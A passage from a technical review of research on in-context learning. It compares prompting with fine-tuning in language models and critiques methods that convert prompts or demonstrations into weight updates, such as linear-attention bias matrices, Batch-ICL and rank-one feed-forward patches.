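 0   0   0            −1/3   −1/3    2/3
```

The matrix on the right has the same effect if the model stores the label along the direction (1, 1, 1) instead of in the third entry, and the inputs at right angles to that direction. It erases the label and preserves every dot product between inputs, but has no zeros. Nothing in pretraining encourages a language model to keep inputs and labels in separate entries. But a change of coordinates can't alter the rank, which is 2 for both matrices. Counting the directions that the product of the key and query matrices maps to zero would be a fairer test than counting zeros.

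Shen and colleagues also compared versions of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, saved late in its pretraining. The weights kept changing while the model's ability to learn in context stayed about the same. The researchers infer that this ability cannot depend on one special set of weights. But very different weights can compute the same function, and most of the changes may be unrelated to in-context learning.

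Their more serious objection is that the construction's step size has the number of demonstrations built in. But softmax normalization partly solves this problem, as it did in He and colleagues' tests.

### Output distributions in LLaMA-7B

In their main experiment, Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B one, two, four or eight demonstrations from AGNews, SST-2, CB or RTE (another dataset about whether one text implies another). They fine-tuned copies on the same demonstrations for up to 200 passes, with four learning rates, and compared the models in three ways:

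- Accuracy, where the correct label must be the most probable token in the whole vocabulary.
- Token overlap, the share of the ten most probable tokens that two models have in common.
- Overlap cosine similarity, which compares the probabilities of the shared tokens and reduces the result as the number of unshared tokens grows.

All three showed a clear gap between prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting was usually more accurate and improved faster with more demonstrations. Replacing prompting with fine-tuning also changed the output distributions more than reordering the demonstrations in the prompt did. The gap was about as large in three other models with 1.5 to 6 billion weights.

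With a single demonstration, some version of fine-tuning was about as accurate as prompting on each dataset. Shen and colleagues do not count this as a match, because the best version differed between datasets and the two methods still produced different probabilities.

Training on 512 examples instead of eight made a large difference to accuracy:

| Dataset | Fine-tuned on 8 examples | Fine-tuned on 512 examples |
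|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 42% | 69% |
| CB | 39% | 72% |
| SST-2 | 49% | 75% |
| RTE | 36% | 65% |

According to Shen and colleagues, fine-tuning needs many more examples to match what prompting achieves with a few. They suggest that prompting may instead help the model recognize a task and use what it already knows about it. The result is good evidence that the two methods differ in efficiency, but weaker evidence that they differ in kind, since the efficiency of gradient descent also depends on the starting point, the learning rate and which weights it can change.

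The comparison of output distributions has a more basic weakness. Shen and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with one another, for instance after 20 passes with a high learning rate and after 200 passes with a low one, and most pairs had little overlap too. If two real runs of gradient descent can differ this much, low overlap between prompting and one such run doesn't rule out that prompting works by gradient descent. It shows only that prompting matched none of the runs they tried.

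They also tried to test the inner-model claim by training only the value matrix of a single layer, in the middle of the model or near the top. The gaps between prompting and fine-tuning remained. However, this is still gradient descent on the language model, with fewer trained weights and the usual loss on its final output. In the construction, the value matrix stays fixed while attention corrects the labels, and the inner loss depends on the keys and values of that layer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about inner models. They also argued against both claims from the order of demonstrations, but that argument is incomplete when gradient descent takes one example at a time or works under a causal mask.

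### Activations and weight changes in newer models

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), in *IA2*, studied newer models, Qwen3-4B and versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on the demonstrations until training converged, avoiding the weak single pass of the early experiments. They then compared the attention outputs of the prompted and fine-tuned models on 100 test examples from each of several datasets. The outputs were most alike in the first and last layers and differed most in the middle layers, where the researchers expect a model to process the demonstrations as a whole.

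Mishra and colleagues also compared the weight changes produced by two kinds of training. They fine-tuned one set of models to fit the prompt's labels using LoRA, which adds a small trainable change to each chosen weight matrix, and trained a second set to copy the prompted model's attention outputs. The weight changes from the two kinds of training were almost orthogonal, which suggests that reproducing the internal effect of a prompt takes a different change from fitting its labels.

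The orthogonality is less striking than it sounds. In a space of 2,000 dimensions, two random sets of eight directions overlap by only 0.4% on average, so training runs can easily end up almost orthogonal. Models that first copied the activations and then trained on the labels shared about 39% of their directions with the copying models, but they had started from the copying models' weights. A useful baseline would be the overlap between two ordinary fine-tuning runs with different random starts.

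Prompting and fine-tuning also differed in accuracy and calibration on some tasks. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. With four examples from SST2, Qwen3-4B had an accuracy of 85.4% and a calibration error of 0.13 when prompted, compared with 65.2% and 0.22 after fine-tuning. On AGNews, accuracy was low for both prompting (30.0%) and fine-tuning (27.9%), but the calibration error was 0.13 for prompting and 0.52 for fine-tuning. On science questions with renamed answer options, however, both methods had an accuracy of about 88% and a calibration error of 0.07.

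All of this is evidence against the idea that in-context learning works by gradient descent on the model itself. Attention could still train an inner model in the middle layers, where prompting and fine-tuning differ most, because the effect of an inner model need not resemble that of fine-tuning.

### Differences in generalization

Two methods that learn in the same way should make similar inferences about new cases. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash. They gave the model the same facts either as training data or in the prompt. The facts were made up so that the answers would not be in the model's pretraining data. For the largest datasets, the prompt held a random eighth of the training documents, which repeated many of the facts.

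One test gave the model a description of a fictional celebrity and asked for the name. For the people in the test, the training text always gave the name before the description, while other people appeared in both orders. The model was nearly always right with the whole dataset in the prompt but nearly always wrong after ordinary fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model picked names that had appeared as targets in training, regardless of the description.

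Other tests showed smaller differences. Prompting had only a modest advantage over fine-tuning when the model had to reverse comparisons between invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". It did much better on syllogisms. In a larger dataset of invented categories and properties, fine-tuning could reverse some of the facts, perhaps because related facts supported the answer. Prompting hardly helped on that dataset's hardest questions, which were about categories for which the data gave only the parent category.

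Lampinen and colleagues closed most of these gaps by changing the training data. They put the original facts in a model's prompt, had it write out reversals and other inferences, and added these to the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning then often matched or beat prompting. The weights can therefore store the reversed facts, but ordinary gradient steps on the original sentences alone did not store them.

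This is strong evidence against an equivalence between prompting and ordinary fine-tuning, although it comes from one model and from documents that state facts, not from labelled demonstrations. It is only weak evidence against inner models. An outer product vkᵀ maps only from the key to the value, but this need not cause the same failure, because a transformer computes its own keys and values. When a description follows a name, earlier layers can carry the name into the tokens of the description, and a later layer can then use the description as the key and the name as the value.

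Ghosh and colleagues found a different pattern with formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an artificial grammar. They taught these to 18 open models, with up to 13 billion weights, by prompting and by fine-tuning. The test measured how well a model's loss separated grammatical strings from strings with a single error, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After enough training examples, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, the averages for model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. When they changed some of a grammar's rules after the models had learned it, the two methods did about equally well, and both worked only for the smallest change.

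Fine-tuning generalized better here on new strings from the same language, while prompting did better in most of the tests by Lampinen and colleagues. The difference in tasks probably explains much of this. Gradient descent over many passes extracts the statistics of a grammar well, whereas a reversed question is easier to answer when the original sentence is in the prompt. Ghosh and colleagues add that earlier comparisons often conflicted because researchers used different model sizes or numbers of examples for the two methods, or stopped fine-tuning after a few passes.

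The losses of prompting and fine-tuning on individual test strings were positively correlated, but the correlation was always below 0.8 and tended to fall as the number of examples grew. Some correlation is likely for any two methods that start from the same pretrained model. If both were versions of one learning algorithm, however, their losses should become more alike as each approached the true language. The decline suggests that the two methods learn differently, though part of it may arise because fine-tuning improves faster.

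### High similarity without gradient descent

Prompted and fine-tuned models can be very similar when both do the task well. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on six simple tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word or the capital of a country. With 16 examples, prompting averaged 89.3% accuracy, and four kinds of gradient-based training averaged 86.5% to 88.2%. The trained models gave the same output as the prompted model on 81% to 83% of test items. After the last layer, the changes that prompting and training made to the final token's vector had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.82.

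These figures are far higher than the early ones, but much of the agreement in outputs arises because both methods are accurate. At these accuracies, both would be right on 77% to 79% of items even if their errors were unrelated. The similarity after the last layer is also unsurprising, because the vector there determines the output.

Skianis and Likas ran a more direct control, in which other AI models edited the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B without computing any gradients. The edited models agreed with the prompted model on 83% to 85% of items, with last-layer similarities of 0.67 to 0.87. A method that takes no gradient steps can therefore resemble prompting as closely as fine-tuning does. They conclude that these measures show only the result of an update, not the process that produced it.

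The same caution applies to the most favorable recent result, Kaneko and Baldwin's finding that prompting with scored outputs is similar to an actual REINFORCE step. When they varied the number of scored outputs, N, from 2 to 32, the size of the change fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, as it would if each output contributed one share of an averaged gradient. But softmax attention spreads a fixed total weight over its tokens, so each output's influence should shrink in much the same way without any gradient descent.

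Shared mistakes are more informative than shared correct answers, because the task doesn't lead both methods to the same wrong answer. When the prompted Qwen2.5-0.5B was wrong, the models that Skianis and Likas trained by gradient descent gave the same wrong answer in 13% to 18% of cases, and the models edited without gradients did so in 12% to 20%.

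## Turning demonstrations into stored weights

If attention to the demonstrations amounts to a weight update, researchers should be able to compute that update, store it in the model's weights and remove the demonstrations from the prompt. This is a stricter test than measuring how similar a prompted model is to a fine-tuned one, because the edited model must reproduce the prompted model's answers without the demonstrations. Passing it would show that an equivalent update exists, but not that the update comes from gradient descent.

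### Exact conversion for linear attention

*Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the update cannot be stored in the matrices that produce keys and values, even for a single layer of linear attention. The new matrices would have to make the query's own tokens supply the demonstrations' contribution as well as their own. If those tokens are zero vectors, they contribute nothing whatever the matrices are, but the demonstrations still contribute ΔW_ICL.

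A prompt of zero vectors is unrealistic, but ordinary tokens lead to the same contradiction. In the running example with the extra query-side token, the new matrices would have to change that token's contribution from (0, 1) to (5, 4). If the token appears twice, the same matrices give (10, 8), but the correct total is (0, 2) + (5, 3) = (5, 5).

Chen and colleagues therefore add a new parameter to the layer, a bias matrix B:

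output = (B + Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ)q

Here j runs over the tokens that remain in the prompt. If B equals the demonstrations' sum, which is (5, 3) in the running example, the output for every query is the same as before. B is Dai and colleagues' ΔW_ICL, except that the model now stores it.

In a deep model, a program runs the demonstrations through once and stores one such matrix per attention layer. This works because the causal mask keeps the demonstrations' vectors independent of the query. Each layer then outputs the same query vectors as it would with the full prompt, so the nonlinear feed-forward blocks cause no error. If the attention also divides by a running sum of keys, the layer needs a second bias for that sum. In the running example, this bias is (2, 1), which keeps the normalized output at 11/4.

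Deleting the prompt also moves the query to an earlier position, which changes its rotation under rotary encoding. In the earlier example with quarter turns, the demonstrations gave the matrix (−1, 3), and the query (1, 2) at position 2 gave −5. Without the demonstrations, the query is at position 0 and does not rotate. Chen and colleagues compensate by turning the stored matrix back by the number of deleted tokens. Two quarter turns change (−1, 3) into (1, −3), so the result is again 1·1 − 3·2 = −5.

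In tests on linear attention models of several sizes, the converted models' outputs differed from the originals' only by rounding errors, at most about four parts in a million. Another test used a 12-layer model trained on sequences in which certain letters always have the same successor within a sequence, but different successors from one sequence to the next. The model can therefore learn these pairs only from its prompt. Its accuracy in predicting the successors was 99.95% with the prompt, 2.23% without it, and 99.95% after conversion.

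The result is less surprising if we think of linear attention as a running total. The total normally starts at zero, but after conversion it starts at the value it would have reached after the demonstrations. The conversion saves the state of a computation that the model performs anyway, so it is exact for random weights as well as trained ones. The same approach should work for DeltaNet and similar layers, but not for the softmax layers in hybrid models.

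For softmax models, Chen and colleagues approximate the conversion by replacing the exponential with a dot product of random features. They compute the two biases from these features and add them to the numerator and denominator of ordinary softmax attention. In GPT-2, deleting the prompt changed the output scores by 16.56% on average. Adding the biases reduced this change to 9.17%, which is still more than half. One prompt stated that Bill Gates was born in Seattle. After conversion, the model continued "He is the CEO of" with "Microsoft", whereas the original model without the prompt named a cryptocurrency exchange. Chen and colleagues accept that the approximation may not be good enough for practical use and suggest using it as a starting point for fine-tuning.

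### Averaging one-example passes

Other researchers have used the duality as a guide to better prompting, without requiring an exact match. *Batch-ICL* takes its idea from training on batches, where a program computes each example's gradient separately and averages the results. For N demonstrations, the procedure is:

1. Run the model N times, each time with one demonstration followed by the query.
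2. At a chosen layer, take the attention output at the last token from each run, and average these N vectors.
3. Run the query without demonstrations, replace its output at that layer with the average, and let the remaining layers compute the answer.

With one layer of linear attention, the two runs in the running example give 2 and 9, which average to 5.5. This is half of the usual 11, so the method takes the same step with half the learning rate. With softmax, the method also changes how the demonstrations compete for attention. In separate runs, each demonstration competes only with the query's own tokens, so the more similar demonstration no longer takes attention away from the other. With the extra query-side token, the separate runs give 1.27 and 2.46, which average to 1.87, while a joint prompt gives 2.42.

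The tests used Llama 2 models with four demonstrations and averaged the accuracy over ten sets of demonstrations:

| Dataset | 7B, ordinary prompt | 7B, averaged passes | 13B, ordinary prompt | 13B, averaged passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 54.9% | 58.7% | 63.8% | 69.7% |
| RTE | 53.0% | 65.2% | 78.1% | 79.2% |
| QNLI | 50.7% | 52.4% | 51.1% | 56.7% |
| AGNews | 28.7% | 29.3% | 30.5% | 31.4% |
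| MRPC | 40.5% | 66.9% | 52.4% | 56.5% |

In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, and in MRPC, whether two sentences mean the same thing. The averaged passes did better on every classification test, and their accuracy usually varied less between sets of demonstrations. But several baselines were close to chance, and the researchers used 300 labelled examples to choose the layer, which gave the method information the ordinary prompt did not have. On translation, the method did slightly worse than an ordinary prompt.

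The order of the demonstrations does not affect the method, because it takes an average, which is the same in any order. On SST-2, it beat an ordinary prompt for between 60% and 90% of the possible demonstration orders, depending on the model and the number of demonstrations. It can also use more demonstrations than fit in one prompt. On AGNews, 70 demonstrations exceeded Llama 2's limit of 4,096 tokens, but the larger model's accuracy still rose to 39.1%.

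These gains do not require gradient descent. When the researchers varied the layer at which they averaged in the larger model, averaging in the early layers did not work, but accuracy rose abruptly after them and stayed high up to the last layers. Averaging at the end of the network amounts to combining the predictions of N separate one-example prompts, which usually makes predictions more stable regardless of how the model produces them.

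*Batch-ICL* also doesn't let anyone delete the demonstrations permanently. Every one-example run includes the query, so a new query requires N new runs.

### Repeated passes over the demonstrations

Training usually goes through the examples many times, but a model reads its prompt once. Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Forward Tuning Boosts In-context Learning in Language Models*, imitate repeated training without backpropagation. In a stage they call "Deep-Thinking", the model processes the demonstrations several times. On each pass, the demonstration tokens attend to the keys and values stored from earlier passes and to the current ones. The method then moves the stored keys and values a small step towards the current ones, with momentum. Afterwards it deletes the demonstrations, and the query attends to the stored keys and values.

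Yang and colleagues used one demonstration per class. On SST2, 18 of 20 models improved over ordinary prompting and the other two stayed the same. The smallest OPT model, with 125 million weights, rose from 55.7% to 72.0%, but the 13-billion-weight version only from 94.0% to 94.8%. In a later version of the paper, Llama 2 13B improved from 45.1% to 47.6% on MMLU. We would expect no losses on SST2 if the researchers could keep a single pass whenever more passes didn't help. In the later version, they chose the number of passes using separate examples.

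This procedure has no loss function. Yang and colleagues treat the difference between the current and stored keys or values as a gradient, but that difference may be unrelated to errors on the demonstrations. In the first layer, every pass produces the same keys and values, so repetition adds no information, even if an inner model fits the demonstrations badly. A second gradient step on squared error would instead use the errors left after the first.

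Another plausible explanation for the gains is that the repeated passes partly remove the restriction of the causal mask, which Ding and colleagues had found to hurt accuracy. From the second pass on, the first demonstration can attend to stored keys and values from later demonstrations.

The method lets a program delete the demonstration text and reuse the result for any query. But it still stores a key and a value for every demonstration token in every layer, so it does not compress the demonstrations into weights. A program could instead store the original keys and values from a single pass, which would reproduce ordinary prompting exactly.

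### A feed-forward update that works with any attention

Dherin and colleagues put the update in the feed-forward block instead of in attention. Let a be the attention output for a query without the context, and a′ the output with it. In a real layer, both also include the vector from the residual connection. The feed-forward block begins by multiplying this vector by a matrix W. To replace the context, we need an update that satisfies

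(W + ΔW)a = Wa′

One solution is

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / |a|²

Multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a′ − a), which is exactly the missing part, because aᵀa = |a|². The rest of the block then receives the same input as before, so the block gives the same output. The derivation assumes only that a is not zero, so it holds for softmax attention and even for a recurrent network in place of attention.

The update is an outer product, so it has rank one, which means all its rows are multiples of a single vector. Many other matrices would also satisfy the equation, but Dherin and colleagues prove that this one has the smallest sum of squared entries.

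For example, let W be the identity matrix, a = (1, 0) and a′ = (1, 1). The difference a′ − a is (0, 1), and the formula gives

```
 ΔW  =   0   0        W + ΔW  =   1   0
         1   0                    1   1
```

The updated matrix turns (1, 0) into (1, 1), as required. But it leaves (0, 1) unchanged, because ΔW has no effect on vectors orthogonal to a. If the context also adds (0, 1) to the attention output for this second query, the result should be (0, 2), which requires a different update with its 1 in the bottom right corner.

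An update for one query is much weaker than what fine-tuning produces. Computing it requires a′, which requires running the model on that same query with the context. That run already produces the attention output that the update is supposed to supply.

The dependence on the query remains even with linear attention, where a′ − a is ΔW_ICL q. The formula then becomes

ΔW = W · ΔW_ICL · (qaᵀ / |a|²)

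The middle factor is the same for every query, and Chen and colleagues store it as a bias. Only the last factor changes, because the update is in a layer that receives *a* instead of *q*.

With a residual connection, the context also changes the part of the vector that bypasses the feed-forward block. A second update accounts for this by adding a′ − a to the block's final bias. In a deeper model, a program can apply both updates layer by layer. Dherin and colleagues checked this in a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, where the outputs agreed to about one part in a million.

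They also compared the implicit updates with actual fine-tuning of the feed-forward weights on the same regression examples. Test loss fell similarly, and the two kinds of update pointed in similar directions. We learn little about the updates from the loss, because the implicit updates reproduce the prompted model's predictions by construction, so their loss curve is just that model's. The similar directions are more informative. An untrained network would be a useful baseline here, as it was when Deutch and colleagues examined the similarity of attention outputs.

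### Extending the update to real language models

The first version of this theory did not quite fit standard transformers. Innocenti and Achour extended it in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (December 2025) to every token position and every layer, and to layers that normalize their vectors before attention and before the feed-forward block. The formula is the same, except that the full inputs to the feed-forward matrix after normalization replace a and a′.

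Innocenti and Achour compared predicted and actual losses in five-layer transformers trained on linear regression with two-entry inputs. The two matched throughout training. They also compared the directions of the updates. Within a layer, the updates for different token positions formed a pattern that looked similar from layer to layer, but the updates for the last token showed no consistent relation between layers.

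The extension to other positions also shows that the equality requires little of a model. In the theorem, a layer receives only the query, and the update makes it output whatever it would have output for any chosen token in the full prompt. The update can therefore turn the query into a different token altogether, so it cannot by itself be evidence of learning.

*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2026) covers current models such as Gemma, Llama and Falcon. Many of these have no final bias to absorb the change on the residual path. In Llama and Falcon, an update to the last feed-forward matrix can absorb it instead. Gemma normalizes the block's output and then multiplies each entry by a trained scale, so the update can go into these scales. In a mixture-of-experts model, where only some feed-forward blocks process each token, the update goes into the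 active blocks.

The experiments used Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion weights and a Falcon model with 7 billion. In one experiment, the prompt asked for a weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. A program ran the model with the full prompt, recorded every layer's output, and computed weight updates that reproduced these outputs without the prompt. It repeated this for every new token. With 32-bit numbers, the edited Gemma always produced the same next token as the model with the prompt. With 16-bit numbers, which are common in practice, it matched on 87.5% of tokens, because the formula for the scales divides by numbers that can be close to zero. A more stable formula, which Falcon did not need, raised this to 100%.

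These models are small by current standards, but their size should matter little, apart from rounding errors, because the result is an algebraic identity. The greater limitation is having to compute new weights for each token. The paper also acknowledges that expressing context as a weight change does not show that a transformer runs such a learning algorithm.

### Averaging the updates into a reusable one

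A stored update is useful only if it works for queries that the program has not seen. Dherin and colleagues proposed computing the exact updates for a set of sample queries and fitting one fixed matrix, which they call a "thought patch", to them. In the example above, the matrix with bottom row (1, 1) and zeros elsewhere is right for both (1, 0) and (0, 1). But for a third query with a = (1, 1), it adds 2 to the second entry, where the context adds only 1. The least-squares fit to all three queries has bottom row (0.67, 0.67) and adds 0.67, 0.67 and 1.33 to their second entries.

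As Dherin and colleagues increased the number of sample queries from 1 to 100 in a one-layer regression transformer, the patched model's outputs on new queries came closer to those of the model with the full context.

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, turned this into a method for language models. It uses a handful of sample inputs with answers, and processes one layer at a time:

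1. Run the original model with an instruction and record the attention outputs aᵢ′.
2. Run the patched model on the same text without the instruction and record aᵢ.
3. Average the differences aᵢ′ − aᵢ to get a fixed vector for the residual path.
4. Find the fixed matrix M that comes closest to satisfying Maᵢ = W(aᵢ′ − aᵢ) for all the recorded vectors, and add it to W, scaled by a learning rate.

The solution to the last step is

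M = (Σᵢ W(aᵢ′ − aᵢ)aᵢᵀ)(Σᵢ aᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹

The first factor is a sum of outer products, as in the dual form, and the second corrects for overlap between the vectors aᵢ. The fixed vector gives a reason for the existing practice of activation steering, in which researchers average the change an instruction makes to a model's internal vectors and add it back to control the model.

Mazzawi and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 3 1B:

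| Task | With the instruction or dictionary in the prompt | Patched model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three digits | 100% | 100% |
| Translate French words | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translate Spanish words | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Match countries and capitals | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Look up a value in a new 8-entry dictionary | 100% | 99% |
| Look up a value in a new 32-entry dictionary | 100% | 91% |

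The translation scores measure similarity of meaning. The patch also taught the model to rewrite toxic sentences. It reduced the share of toxic outputs to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% for the instruction itself, but the rewritten sentences were less similar to the reference answers. Mazzawi and colleagues describe performance on the translation and capital tasks as highly comparable to prompting, which overstates the result for the capitals.

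The dictionaries are the best test of storing new information, and they also show the method's main weakness. When the questions were worded differently from those used to compute the patch, accuracy fell from 99% to 79.1% for 8 entries and from 91% to 42.7% for 32. This is the two-query problem on a larger scale. The least-squares matrix is unique only if the sample vectors span the space, and a few short texts probably cannot do this when each vector has over a thousand components. A reworded question can then produce vectors in directions that the fit did not determine.

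Most of these prompts contain an instruction for a task the model can already do, and none contains labelled demonstrations of an unfamiliar rule, so we can't tell from the results how well a reusable patch can replace a few-shot prompt. Because the sample texts include answers, ordinary fine-tuning on the same texts would be a useful comparison.

*Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes* (November 2026) does the reverse. It converts a weight update into a fixed vector and adds that vector to the hidden states at every token position, leaving the weights unchanged. Accuracy was nearly identical to that of the original update. The vector is the same for every input, so how the update's effect varies with the input probably mattered little on those tasks.

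### Comparing the methods

| Method | Exact? | Valid for | Architecture | Gradient step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias matrices | Yes | All queries | Linear attention with a causal mask | On the inner-product loss |
| Bias matrices from random features | No | All queries | Softmax attention | Only for the approximated attention |
| Averaged one-example passes | No | One query | Standard transformer | Only if attention is linear |
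| Repeated forward passes | No | All queries | Standard transformer | No loss |
| Rank-one feed-forward update | Yes | One query | Any attention, then a feed-forward block | On a loss built from the update |
| Averaged feed-forward updates | No | All queries, best near the samples | Any attention, then a feed-forward block | No, a least-squares solution |

Only linear attention allows an update that is both exact and valid for every query. With softmax attention, the updates these methods produce have only one of these properties.

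Any matrix can be written as a gradient step on some loss, and in general the rank-one update is a gradient step only in this sense. The averaged updates, by contrast, minimize a squared error that the researchers fix in advance, but its targets are the prompted model's internal vectors rather than the correct labels. If a prompt leads the model to a wrong answer, a better fit therefore makes the patched model more likely to repeat it.
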